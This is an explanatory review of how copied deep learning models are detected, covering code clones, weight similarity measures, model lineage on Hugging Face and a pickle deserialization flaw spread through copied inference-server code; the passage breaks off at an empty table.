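# Detecting cloned deep learning models: shared code, shared weights, and what they show about a model's origin

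## What counts as a copy of a model

A deep learning model is a program that runs data through a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose constants come from training on examples. Training a large model takes a lot of money and computing time, so developers often start from one that someone else has trained. Detecting cloned models means working out whether one model came from another, and how. Software engineers do this to find copied code, companies do it to learn what they have installed, and laboratories do it when they suspect a rival of presenting their work as its own.

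Most of this reuse is permitted, and much of it is useful. Developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that it held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Open models usually come with a licence. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives Apache 2.0 and Meta's Llama 2 Community License as examples, and both let other people modify and redistribute a model on certain conditions. A small team can then adapt a strong model to its own language or subject without paying for the original training. Reuse becomes a problem when a publisher breaks the conditions or doesn't disclose the source model. Publishers can easily leave out the source, because Hugging Face doesn't require them to name a base model and nobody verifies what they enter.

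### Code, architecture and weights

A toy model might estimate the price of a flat as 3 × floor area + 4 × number of rooms. Its source code is the script that builds and trains it. Its architecture is the form of the sum, with two inputs, a multiplier for each, and one output. Its weights are the numbers 3 and 4.

Another developer could run the same script with the number of inputs set to five and train on fresh data. The resulting model would have the same code but a different architecture and different weights. Someone could also write the two-input sum independently in another programming language, train it on sales in another city and get weights of 7 and 1. That model would share only its architecture with the original. If a developer wrote new code for a larger network and copied in 3 and 4 as the starting values of two of its connections, the two models would share only those weights.

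OpenLLaMA and Amber follow the design of Meta's Llama, but their makers trained them from scratch. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied six separately trained models that share the Llama-7B design. They also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B appears to reuse the embedding layer (the table that turns words into numbers) and some attention matrices from Mistral-7B, even though the two models have different architectures.

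Two networks of the same design that are trained separately end up with different weights, even on the same data, because training starts from random numbers. Matching weights are therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a matching design.

### Four types of code clone

Researchers have a settled vocabulary for copies of source code. Jebnoun, Rahman and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *Clones in Deep Learning Code* with a short function that applies a standard curve, either the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent, to its input.

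| Type | What may differ between the two fragments | The example function |
|---|---|---|
| 1, exact | Spacing, layout and comments | One copy has an extra comment |
| 2, renamed | Also the names of variables and functions, and data types | The input is "X" in one copy and "input" in the other |
| 3, edited | Also some added, deleted or changed lines | One copy has two more lines, for a third curve |
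| 4, same function written differently | Everything except the result | One version tests each option in turn, the other looks it up in a table |

Jebnoun and colleagues searched 79 deep learning projects and 79 ordinary ones for Type 1 to 3 clones, using NiCad, a detector that compares the text of code fragments. For Type 3, they accepted fragments that differed by up to 30%. Type 4 clones need not share any text, so text comparison mostly misses them, and the study left them out.

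All three types of clone were more common in the deep learning projects. When the researchers sorted the clones in six projects by hand, 36% were in code that constructs the model. They say developers clone code because each new model calls the same libraries in the same order, and because copying code that already works is safer than writing it again. A code clone is therefore weak evidence of where a trained model came from, since two projects can share a training script without sharing any weights.

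### Measuring the distance between two sets of weights

The simplest comparison of weights writes each model's numbers out as one long list and measures the angle between the two lists. The cosine of that angle is the cosine similarity. For lists a and b of n numbers each,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²)).

Suppose a developer trains the toy model a little further and its weights move from (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9). The top of the fraction is 3 × 3.1 + 4 × 3.9 = 24.9, the bottom is 5 × 4.982 = 24.91, and the cosine is 0.9996. The cosine between the original weights and (4, −3) is 0. The cosine between the original weights and (6, 8) is 1, because doubling every weight leaves the direction unchanged.

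Two unrelated lists of only two numbers can easily have a high cosine by chance, but this almost never happens with lists of billions, where the cosine is close to zero. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.034 across 588 pairs of unrelated language models. The exception is the small group of weights in normalization layers, which tend to be positive and close together in any model, so their cosine is high even without copying.

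### What each kind of reuse does to the weights

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually for a short time, and changes its weights only slightly. More training changes them more. Tang and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-2-7b with models other developers had made from it. The cosine was 0.999 after 370 million tokens of further training (a token is a word or part of one), 0.93 after 13 billion, and 0.51 after the 700 billion used to make Llemma, a model for mathematics. Even 0.51 is far above the background of 0.034.

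Zhang and colleagues had earlier published very different figures for some of the same pairs. For WizardMath, a fine-tune on 1.8 billion tokens, they reported a cosine of 0.025, while Tang and colleagues found 0.9996. Tang's team matched corresponding parts of the two models before comparing them, whereas Zhang's team flattened each model's weights into a single list. The figures probably differ because some fine-tunes add a few entries to the vocabulary. Each addition shifts every later weight in the list, so the formula multiplies unrelated weights. A reported cosine means little without an explanation of how the weights were lined up.

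Quantization rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, but the rounding errors go in all directions, so the overall direction of the list of weights changes little. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original and got a similarity score of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Some file formats pack the rounded numbers in a way that blocks a direct comparison, and Tang and colleagues had to leave seven quantized models out of their cosine test for this reason.

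Merging combines the weights of several models, often as a weighted average, and needs neither the original training data nor much computing. The merged model stays close to all its parents. Zhang and colleagues found cosines of about 0.999 between EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merged model, and each of the three models merged to make it. Such cosines are stronger evidence that the models share a base than that these particular models were merged. The parents of a merge are normally fine-tunes of one base model and already have cosines above 0.99 with each other, so another fine-tune of that base could score almost as high without having been part of the merge.

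Distillation differs from other kinds of copying because no weights pass between the models. The developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Bin Adil and Aamir state that weight comparison cannot detect it. FuseLLM-7B's developers, for example, took Llama-2-7b and trained it further on the combined word predictions of Llama-2-7b, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. Zhang and colleagues measured FuseLLM-7B's cosine similarity at 0.9997 with Llama-2-7b, which supplied the starting weights, but at 0.02 with OpenLLaMA and zero with MPT-7B.

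### False positives and missed copies

Someone has to choose the cosine similarity at which two models count as related. A false positive is a pair of independently made models that the test flags as related, and a missed copy is a related pair that it fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are related. Recall is the share of related pairs that the test flags.

Tang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for several methods. Cosine similarity found 77 of 84 related pairs and flagged none of the 588 unrelated ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 92%. REEF, Zhang and colleagues' method, instead compares activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces while processing an input. In a slightly larger pool, it found all 98 related pairs but also flagged all 672 unrelated ones, for a precision of 13% and a recall of 100%.

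This is a poor result for REEF, whose inventors had reported an average score of 0.96 for derivatives of Llama-2-7b and 0.24 for unrelated models. Tang and colleagues propose a competing method, so their finding calls for some caution, but they do explain the failure. With 200 test inputs and thousands of activations for each, REEF's formula gives high scores even to random numbers (0.976 in one of their trials). After they corrected this bias, seven unrelated models still had an average similarity of 0.69. They think this is because models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways.

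Precision also depends on how rare copies are. Suppose a test catches every copy and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. Among 10,000 pairs that include ten copies, it would flag those ten and about a hundred unrelated pairs, so roughly nine in ten flags would be wrong. This problem occurs on sites that host millions of models.

Zhu and colleagues control false positives differently. The hidden units of a network, which hold its intermediate results, have no natural order, so a developer can shuffle them, along with the weights attached to them, without changing the model's behavior. If two models are independent, a shuffled version of one should resemble the other about as closely as the unshuffled version does. The researchers therefore shuffle one model many times and count how often a shuffled version matches the other model at least as well as the unshuffled version does. The result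 is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were independent.

Among 210 pairs of 21 models, all 69 related pairs had very small p-values. The team also trained two models of the same design on the same data from different random starts, and compared them with four measures at four stages of training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, about what chance would produce. For models that really were derived from Llama 2, two of the same measures had given p-values too small for the computer to store.

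A low cosine does not rule out copying, because someone can disguise a copied model by reordering its internal parts without changing its function. When Tang and colleagues reordered Llama-3.1-8B this way, its cosine with the original fell to 0.04. Heavy pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, has a similar effect. Tang and colleagues measured cosines of 0.03 or less between Llama-2-7b and the Sheared-LLaMA models, which were openly pruned from it.

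Toolmakers would mostly rather miss a copy than make a false accusation. In April 2026, the networking company Cisco published a "Model Provenance Constitution" that treats two models as independent whenever the evidence is ambiguous. Cisco reasons that a false positive leads straight to a licensing accusation or a security alert, whereas a later audit may still catch a missed copy. Bin Adil and Aamir make the same choice for their tool.

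### With and without access to the weights

All these comparisons need the model's files. Researchers call this white-box access, which *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines as access to the parameters, architecture and internal activations as well as the outputs. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which sometimes include word probabilities. A product's customers often have less access, and *Stemma* (2026) deals with suspect models that return only text.

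Outputs are a poorer guide to a model's origin. They vary from one run to the next, as *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out, and further training can change them a great deal. Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to the next word. By that measure, CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than Amber and the original Llama were, although neither of those two shares weights with Llama 2.

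### Lineage and similarity

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models from which it was made, whether or not anyone can establish that chain. Provenance here means as much of the lineage as records or tests can establish. Similarity between two models is only evidence of shared lineage. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, stresses the difference between similarity and lineage and lists other things that can make models alike: common training data, the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), the same teacher, or similar training goals.

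Similarity also has no direction. The cosine of a with b equals the cosine of b with a, so a high value could mean that a came from b, b came from a, or both came from a third model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) represents lineage as a tree with a base model at the root and an arrow from each parent to its children. Finding the direction of the arrows takes more information than similarity provides. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), the tree-recovery method infers direction from the statistical shape of the weights, so it requires the weight files. The black-box test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) can show that two models are related but not which came first.

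People also disagree about which facts should count as evidence of descent. The researchers cited here would all call Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA unrelated, since a common design is not descent, but they disagree about distillation. Cisco counts it as "indirect descent", alongside fine-tuning, quantization and merging, while Zhu and colleagues call two models independent even if one learned from the other's outputs. Chang and colleagues, who follow Cisco's definition, add that formal distillation counts but that training on another model's synthetic text, taken alone, does not, although both involve learning from another model's output.

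Cisco's definition therefore includes distillation, a link between models that comparing weights cannot detect. To establish a link, Cisco asks for official documentation, a direct check of the model files, or an outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Checking the files does not reveal distillation, so if the developer has not disclosed it and no outside analysis has shown it, Cisco classifies the student model as independent under its rule for ambiguous evidence.

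## Copied code and architectures in 55,997 PyTorch projects

Source code is easier to compare than weights because it is short text and much of it is public. In *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis*, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared the code of 55,997 projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing source code. All the projects use PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks. For each project, the researchers compiled a bill of materials (BOM), which lists the outside libraries the project uses, the pre-trained models it calls and the network modules it defines.

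### Choosing projects and finding their modules

The researchers began with all 78,243 Python projects on GitHub that had "pytorch" in their names or topic labels. They removed projects whose names or descriptions contained words such as "tutorial", "example" or "demo", then projects without any network modules, and finally the 5% that scored lowest on a standard measure of activity and upkeep. Developers often tag their code at each release, and the researchers counted each tagged state as a version. If a project had no tags, they counted the current state of its main branch as its only version. The final collection had 93,647 versions.

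A module in PyTorch is a class (a named block of code) that builds on PyTorch's own class, torch.nn.Module. It can be one layer or a whole network, and the average is about 50 lines long. To find modules, the researchers' program starts with a table that contains only torch.nn.Module, adds every class that builds on something in the table, and repeats this until the table stops growing. Many modules build on torch.nn.Module only through other classes, so a search for direct mentions of it would miss them.

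The team checked the program's results by hand on 100 projects, 20 from each of five size groups. It found all 1,271 modules and 2,431 libraries. It missed two of the 83 calls to pre-trained models because the user enters those models' names at run time.

### Matching modules by hash

Comparing every pair of the collection's 3,102,311 modules would require nearly five trillion comparisons. Ren and colleagues avoided this by computing a hash for each module. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never do.

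Before hashing, the program applies three rules. It deletes comments and whitespace, gives variables standard names, and replaces numbers and quoted text with placeholders. Suppose one project contains this invented module, which applies 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels to an image:

```python
class Block(nn.Module):
    # first image layer
    def __init__(self, channels):
        super().__init__()
        self.conv = nn.Conv2d(channels, 64, 3)

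    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(self.conv(x))
```

Another project contains a version with no comment, other variable names, and 128 filters of 5 × 5 pixels:

```python
class Block(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, width):
        super().__init__()
        self.conv = nn.Conv2d(width, 128, 5)

    def forward(self, image):
        return torch.relu(self.conv(image))
```

With "v1" and "v2" as the standard names and "NUM" as the placeholder, both become the same string:

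```text
classBlock(nn.Module):def__init__(self,v1):super().__init__()self.conv=nn.Conv2d(v1,NUM,NUM)defforward(self,v2):returntorch.relu(self.conv(v2))
```

The two modules therefore have the same hash. Ren and colleagues call all modules that share a hash a clone family, and they link two projects whenever both contain a member of the same family. They found 2,135,351 such links between versions. A project with many releases can add many links for one copied module, so this total is not the number of times a module was copied.

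The third rule makes the match looser than it may seem. The two invented modules belong to one family even though their layers differ in size and they are therefore not strictly the same architecture.

The match is very strict in another respect. If the second developer had changed the last line to add the original image to the result, the hash would be different and the module would count as original. Such edited copies are Type 3 clones. Ren and colleagues excluded Type 3 and Type 4 clones because researchers define them less consistently and detect them less reliably. They cite evidence that exact and renamed copies are the main forms of reuse in open-source software.

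Other data on deep learning code suggest that this choice leaves out many clones. Mo and colleagues studied clones in 45 deep learning projects and 45 ordinary ones. Their data page, *RQ3* (2022), lists 60,710 clones in the deep learning projects, about 80% of them Type 3. Jebnoun and colleagues also found more Type 3 clones than any other type. But both studies looked at copies within a project, and developers may edit a module less when they take it whole from someone else's project.

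The hash can also produce false positives. A module that only wraps a standard function may take four or five lines, and two developers could easily write the same lines independently. This is much less likely for a module of 50 lines.

### How much of the code is copied

Ren and colleagues do not report what share of the modules are clones. Their module total would not be a good base for that figure, because it counts the modules in every version of every project, including those that did not change between releases. The total is also approximate, as the yearly counts in the paper add up to about 2.94 million.

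To test a tool built on the collection, the researchers looked at projects added in December 2024, which contained 14,467 modules. Of these, 45.2% were new to the collection, and about 55% matched an earlier module. The researchers see the 45.2% as a sign of considerable innovation, but it also includes edited copies and modules copied from outside the collection, so the true share of original modules was probably lower.

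Earlier studies measured how much code developers duplicate inside their own projects. Jebnoun and colleagues compared 59 pairs of Python projects and found more clones in the deep learning projects. They found no statistically significant difference in 14 pairs written in C# or six in Java, but with so few projects they could easily have missed a real difference.

Mo and colleagues' page gives the share of cloned code in 42 deep learning projects. The average is 16%, with a range from 1.1% in tensorpack to 51.1% in tianshou. Jebnoun and colleagues cite earlier research that put the share in ordinary software at 7% to 23%, so 16% is not unusual. However, percentages from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different detectors and settings.

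Duplicated code is harder to change because a developer who fixes a mistake in one copy has to find the others. Jebnoun and colleagues found that most clones in deep learning code are in different files from their copies. Mo and colleagues found that developers changed about 10% of clones together with their copies, and that this happened in 34 of the 45 deep learning projects. The share of clones changed together was 6% for those of 5 to 20 lines and 60% for those of more than 100 lines.

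Jebnoun and colleagues also examined the link between clones and bugs. They picked out changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug", "fix" or "problem", and checked whether the changed lines were in cloned code. Cloned code was more likely to have bugs than other code, and Type 3 clones were the most likely to have them. This may be because developers introduce mistakes when they adapt a copy.

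The researchers sorted the clones in six projects by hand. Code that constructs the model made up 36% of all these clones and 50% of those with bug fixes. The published percentages are consistent with a total of only 30 buggy clones, so this difference could be due to chance. Searching for words like "fix" is also a rough way to find bugs, since developers use the same words for other changes.

### From image networks to Transformers

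Ren and colleagues listed the ten most reused modules of each year from 2017 to 2024. In 2017, when PyTorch was new, developers mostly copied simple parts such as the sigmoid function and padding, which adds a border to an image. From 2018 to 2020 they copied parts of ResNet and Inception, two networks for recognising images. From 2021 on, they mostly copied parts of the Transformer, the design behind most language models. Its central component, attention, lets a network relate each part of its input to the others.

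The researchers also measured how far modules spread between fields. They assigned projects to seven fields, such as computer vision and natural language processing, using keywords in their names and topic labels. They then calculated the entropy of each clone family,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₇ log p₇),

where each p is the share of the family's modules in one field, and an empty field adds zero. A family that stays in one field has an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, a family split equally between two fields has an entropy of 0.69. The average rose every year, from 0.157 in 2017 to 0.485 in 2024. For a family in two fields, this is like moving from a 96:4 split to an 81:19 split.

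Ren and colleagues conclude that developers increasingly reuse general-purpose modules across fields, but the way projects are labelled may explain part of the rise. A project can belong to several fields, and its modules count in all of them. One project labelled both "transformer" and "nlp" would therefore raise the entropy of its modules even if nobody copied them to another field.

The same problem affects the researchers' measure of overlap between fields, which divides the number of modules found in both by the number found in either. The overlap between Transformers and natural language processing rose from 12.5% in 2018 to 29.6% in 2024. Since nearly all modern language models are Transformers, many projects probably carry both labels. The overlap between Transformers and computer vision was 6% in 2019 and 20% in 2023, but fell to 11% in 2024.

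Ren and colleagues list about 126,000 modules by lifespan and number of fields, and 79% of them appear in only one year. Among the longest-lived are Bottleneck and BasicBlock, two building blocks of ResNet that developers were still using eight years later. Modules found in more fields also tend to last longer, and Ren and colleagues suggest using the number of fields to measure quality. But a module with thousands of copies has more chances to turn up in another field and in a later year, so popularity could explain both its number of fields and its lifespan.

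### Who copied whom

A shared hash doesn't show which project copied from the other, so when two projects contain the same module, Ren and colleagues treat the later project as having reused it from the earlier one.

This rule can easily give the wrong source. Suppose a tutorial publishes a module in January, project A copies it in March and project B copies it in June. The researchers removed tutorials from the collection, so their method would record that B copied from A, even though both copied the tutorial. The same error occurs when the original is in a project without "pytorch" in its name or labels, because the researchers didn't collect those projects.

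Each project without tags has a single version, taken from its current main branch. If that version has the date of its latest change, code written in 2018 could appear newer than a copy made in 2020.

Copies also become harder to recognise over time. In *Unraveling Code Clone Dynamics in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Assi, Hassan and Zou (2024) studied nine frameworks, the large libraries used to build models, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. Using a detector that accepts a similarity of 60%, they found files that matched across frameworks, but the matches gradually disappeared as the frameworks' developers reorganised their code, dropped functions and changed their copies in different ways. A search of today's code may therefore miss copying from years ago, especially if it looks only for exact matches.

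Assi and colleagues describe four patterns in how duplication within a framework changes across releases, which they call "Serpentine", "Rise and Fall", "Decreasing" and "Stable". Where cloned code shrank, developers had rewritten it, replaced it with an outside library or removed the feature it served. Developers fixed bugs in clones under all four patterns, but most often in the "Serpentine" frameworks.

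### Why a shared module does not mean shared weights

The invented module above specifies a layer of 64 filters but does not contain their weights. One hospital could copy BasicBlock and train it from scratch on X-rays, while another could copy it and load weights that someone else trained on photographs. Both projects would contain the same module, but the two models would have no weights in common.

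Developers also reuse complete trained models without copying any modules, by loading them through a library with one line of code. *How are deep learning models similar*, a 2020 study, compared eight image models at three levels, ranging from their structure to their meaning. It concluded that one level may not give a complete picture of how similar two models are.

Ren and colleagues found that only 7.6% of projects call a pre-trained model directly. They think developers prefer to copy a model's code because they can then change it freely. This is plausible, but the study includes no interviews or survey to support it. The researchers also lowered the figure by removing projects that define no modules of their own, since a project that only uses someone else's finished model doesn't need to define any.

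They also searched for calls to eight model collections, including Hugging Face, and for calls made through tools for running language models. A project that loads a weights file from its own disk would probably not match, so the 7.6% is a low estimate of how many projects use existing weights. The number of calls grew from 131 in 2017 to 7,753 in 2024, while the number of versions in the collection grew only twelvefold.

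### Deliberate copying in the Transformers library

Some duplication is deliberate. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, a Python library with code for more than 400 model architectures, and for years it told contributors to copy code. In its 2022 post *Don't Repeat Yourself*, the company reported that attention code appeared in more than 50 model files. Programmers usually avoid such duplication by writing shared code once and calling it wherever it is needed.

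Hugging Face wanted users to be able to understand a model by reading a single file. Giving each model its own code also lets a contributor fix one without breaking the others. The company added that the field changes too fast for anyone to define a standard attention layer, and that researchers rarely change a model's design after publishing it.

Mo and colleagues' data fit that last point. Clones made up 21.6% of the Transformers library, but developers changed only 6.6% of those clones together with their copies.

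To keep the copies consistent, Hugging Face marked them with comments that began "Copied from" and named the source. A tool checked that each marked copy was identical to its source apart from the model's name. When someone changed the source, the tool could update the copies.

The Transformers library still grew too fast. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) describes a three-line function, used to encode word positions, that appeared in more than 70 files. The model files had been growing by about 362 lines a day. Contributors now write a short "modular" file that contains only the new code and lists the parts to take from existing models. A tool expands it into a full model file. If only hand-maintained code is counted, growth fell to about 25 lines a day. For the language model Qwen3, contributors wrote 200 lines and the tool generated a file of about 1,200, according to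 Hugging Face's *The Transformers Library*.

Users still receive one complete file per model, so a clone detector would still find the duplicated code. But the modular files give researchers a written record of where the code came from, which a hash cannot provide. The file for GLM, a language model, takes one component from Phi-3 and its attention layer from Llama, with one change. Hugging Face used these records to draw a map of the library, with Llama at the centre of the text models.

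The map shows the lineage of code, not of weights. A contributor may base a new model's code on Llama's file simply because that file is the closest match, even if the model's makers trained it from scratch.

For models without a modular file, Hugging Face finds likely parents by comparing the text of their code. It uses the Jaccard index, which Ren and colleagues also used to measure overlap between fields. For example, this search linked LLaVA-Video's code to LLaVA's.

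### A security flaw in copied code

When developers copy code, they also copy its mistakes. *ShadowMQ*, a report by Oligo Security, which sells security software, traced one dangerous flaw through several inference servers, the programs that run a trained model and answer users' requests. The Hacker News covered the report in *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* in November 2025.

The flaw involves ZeroMQ, a common library for sending messages between programs, and pickle, a common Python format for storing data. A pickle file can contain instructions, which Python runs when it opens the file. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and opens it with pickle. The affected servers used this function on network connections without checking who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach such a connection could run their own code on the server.

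Oligo first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then looked for it elsewhere.

| Software | What Oligo found | Response by the time of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | The first case | October 2024: Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | Nearly identical code pattern | May 2025: a newer, safe engine became the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Nearly identical code pattern | May 2025: NVIDIA added a check that messages are genuine |
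| Modular's Max Server | Logic borrowed from vLLM and SGLang | June 2025: Modular replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | A file that begins "Adapted from vLLM" | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | The same flaw | No fix |

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose developers named the source at the top of the file. Oligo also names the sources for Max Server. For the other servers, its report shows only that the code is very similar. The function is part of a popular library and its documentation gives little warning of the risk, so different teams could have made the same mistake independently. The Hacker News traces the problem to Meta's code, but Oligo's report contains no file copied from Meta.

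Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet. Only some clearly belonged to inference servers, so the total is not a count of vulnerable AI systems.

In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, described two more places where SGLang's server opened messages from the network with pickle. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. A CERT/CC notice in May reported another, in the part that schedules the generation of images and other media. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported a further flaw in July, when there was no patch. The maintainers had begun moving to msgpack, but pickle was still the default setting. CERT/CC does not report that anyone copied these later flaws from another project, so they may be new cases of the same unsafe practice.

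Ren and colleagues' method would not have found the copy in SGLang because it compares only network modules, not code that handles messages. Even if it covered all code, it would have missed the copy, because the SGLang developers had adapted the file and a single added line changes a hash. A list of the project's libraries would not reveal the copy either, because a file pasted into a project does not appear as a separate component. To find such copies, a security team has to search the code itself for the dangerous pattern, as Oligo did.

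## Duplicate files and family trees on Hugging Face

Two projects can share code without sharing any weights, so anyone tracing a trained model has to look at the weight files. Hugging Face hosts millions of these files publicly. Some are exact copies, which a computer can find quickly. Many more are altered copies, and to trace one of those, a user has to trust the publisher's description or compare the weights.

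### Exact copies

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, searched for duplicate files to save disk space on Hugging Face, where the storage occupied by public models had grown nearly sixfold in a year. They hashed every model file, much as Ren and colleagues did for network modules, and counted the files whose hash had already appeared. Of 5,688,779 files, 1,182,818 (about one in five) were duplicates.

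Deleting the duplicates would free 0.97 of 11.89 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), or only 8.2% of the storage, because the average duplicate is about 0.8 gigabytes and the average file is 2.1. A third of all repositories contained at least one duplicated file, often because people re-upload popular models such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B unchanged, according to Wang and colleagues.

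As with code, a matching hash doesn't show who copied whom, and a single changed weight gives the file a new hash.

Hashing smaller pieces catches some of the altered copies, because a model file contains many tensors, grouped into layers, and a developer may leave some of them unchanged. The researchers tried pieces of four sizes on 1,742 models totaling 20 terabytes. The smallest was the chunk, a stretch of the file whose boundaries don't depend on the model's structure. The program cuts the file wherever a running calculation over its contents reaches a set value, so an insertion moves only the cuts near it.

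| Piece | Average size | Data removed as duplicate | Speed | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 3,717 MB | 3.8% | 6,503 MB/s | Unchanged uploads only |
| Layer | 306 MB | 7.5% | 1,290 MB/s | Layers in which no tensor has changed |
| Tensor | 41.6 MB | 11.1% | 1,350 MB/s | Single unchanged tensors |
| Chunk | 0.085 MB | 12.1% | 52 MB/s | Also unchanged parts of an altered tensor |

Comparing chunks reveals little duplication that comparing tensors misses, and most of the repeated chunks were tensor data. In one model the researchers examined closely, the only major difference was in the embedding layer. They think the developer had added words to the vocabulary, which changes the tensor's hash but leaves most of its contents unchanged. Chunks are also slow to process and produced 222 million hashes in this test, compared with 452,000 for tensors.

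A large tensor that appears unchanged in two models is very strong evidence of shared weights. A small tensor filled with zeros or ones is not, because two developers could easily produce it independently. Exact matching is of limited use for tracing a model's origin, however, because fine-tuning evidently changes most tensors at least a little. Only 11% of the data consisted of repeated tensors, even though all 1,742 models belonged to five families.

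### Counting the bits that differ

Altered copies matter more than exact ones because there are so many of them. Wang and colleagues used publishers' own descriptions to sort about 449,000 language models into base and fine-tuned models, and 99.64% were fine-tuned. This figure doesn't cover all of Hugging Face, which then hosted over 1.5 million models of all kinds. The researchers think the true share among language models is even higher, since some fine-tunes have no usable description.

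They first subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of three models fine-tuned from it. The differences were tiny and clustered around zero. They then subtracted the same Llama weights from those of three models in the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, and the differences were far larger, although Llama and Mistral have almost identical designs.

They then turned this into a measure called bit distance, which is the average number of bits that differ per weight. For two models with n weights each,

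D(w, ŵ) = (H(w₁, ŵ₁) + H(w₂, ŵ₂) + … + H(wₙ, ŵₙ)) / n,

where H counts the positions at which two binary numbers differ. Most large language models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two) and seven for the fraction. Here is the number 1.0 with its nearest neighbours above and below:

```text
value        hex    sign  exponent  fraction   bits that differ from 1.0
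1.0          3F80   0     01111111  0000000    0
1.0078125    3F81   0     01111111  0000001    1
0.99609375   3F7F   0     01111110  1111111    8
```

The step down to 0.99609375 is half the size of the step up, but it changes eight times as many bits, much as an odometer changes every digit when it rolls from 1000 back to 999. The bit distance of a single weight is therefore a poor measure of how far training has moved it. These jumps matter much less when the distance is averaged over a model's billions of weights.

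Wang and colleagues found that corresponding 16-bit weights in models from different families usually differ in more than six bits, spread over nearly all positions. Two random 16-bit strings differ in eight on average. Within a family, most of the differences are in the last few bits of the fraction, and the sign bit almost never changes.

The researchers measured the bit distance between every pair of 311 models from four families (Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and linked the pairs below a threshold. The models formed dense groups by family, with few links between groups.

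To choose a threshold, the researchers simulated fine-tuning by adding random changes of realistic size to random weights. The simulated distances went up to about 6, but the researchers set the threshold at 4 to keep Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are only about 4 apart, in separate families. With this threshold, the test correctly sorted 93.5% of pairs into same family or different family. It must miss some heavily trained fine-tunes, since these can lie well above 4 in the simulation. Whether a result counts as correct also depends on how the study labels families. It labels Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 as different families, but they may well share weights, since two models trained separately from scratch would normally be more than 6 apart.

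Bit distance works only when the weights of two models line up one to one. The researchers treat any two models with different tensor shapes as unrelated, so they would miss the link between a base model and a fine-tune with an enlarged vocabulary. Reordering the hidden units would also defeat the measure, as it defeats cosine similarity.

Files within a family are similar, which makes them easy to compress. The researchers' storage system, zLLM, removes duplicate files and tensors, then looks for each remaining model's base. It uses the model's description if there is one, and otherwise picks the model at the smallest bit distance. It then stores only the bitwise difference between the model and its base. Most of that difference is zeros, so an ordinary compression program can shrink it a great deal, and the system can still restore the original file exactly.

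zLLM reduced the 1,742 models by 49.5%. The best existing method, which removes duplicate files but compresses each model on its own, managed 34.6%. The five families in the test are all popular ones with well-known base models, so a random selection from the whole site would probably shrink less.

### What publishers declare

A publisher on Hugging Face can name the model a new model is based on and label the new one a fine-tune, a quantization, a merge or an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of an unchanged model). *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected these declarations for all 1,817,398 models public on 25 June 2025 and found 540,838 relations. If adapters count as fine-tunes, 79% of the derived models were fine-tunes, 19% quantizations and 2% merges. The paper gives the same total for relations and derived models, but the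 two totals can't both be exact, because a merge has several parents and one model lists 65.

The declared relations involve 31% of the models, which account for 88% of all downloads. The 49,648 models that other people have built on make up under 3% of all models but receive 82% of the downloads.

Chen and colleagues counted 25,184 model families, of which 80% had five members or fewer and 117 had more than a thousand. The largest, with 32,554 models, descends from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. The longest chain of descent has 40 steps and ends in command-r-1-layer, a name that suggests someone removed the layers of Cohere's Command R one by one.

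*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes a more typical tree, which consists of IBM's Granite 3.1 and its descendants. It has 147 models over five generations. Eighteen of them derive directly from Granite 3.1, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantizations. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants.

To test whether the declarations are right, Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 378 models from the most downloaded tenth of text-generation models (24,686 models). Two of the researchers separately checked each model's origin against its developers' websites and code, and a third settled disagreements.

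| | Models | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
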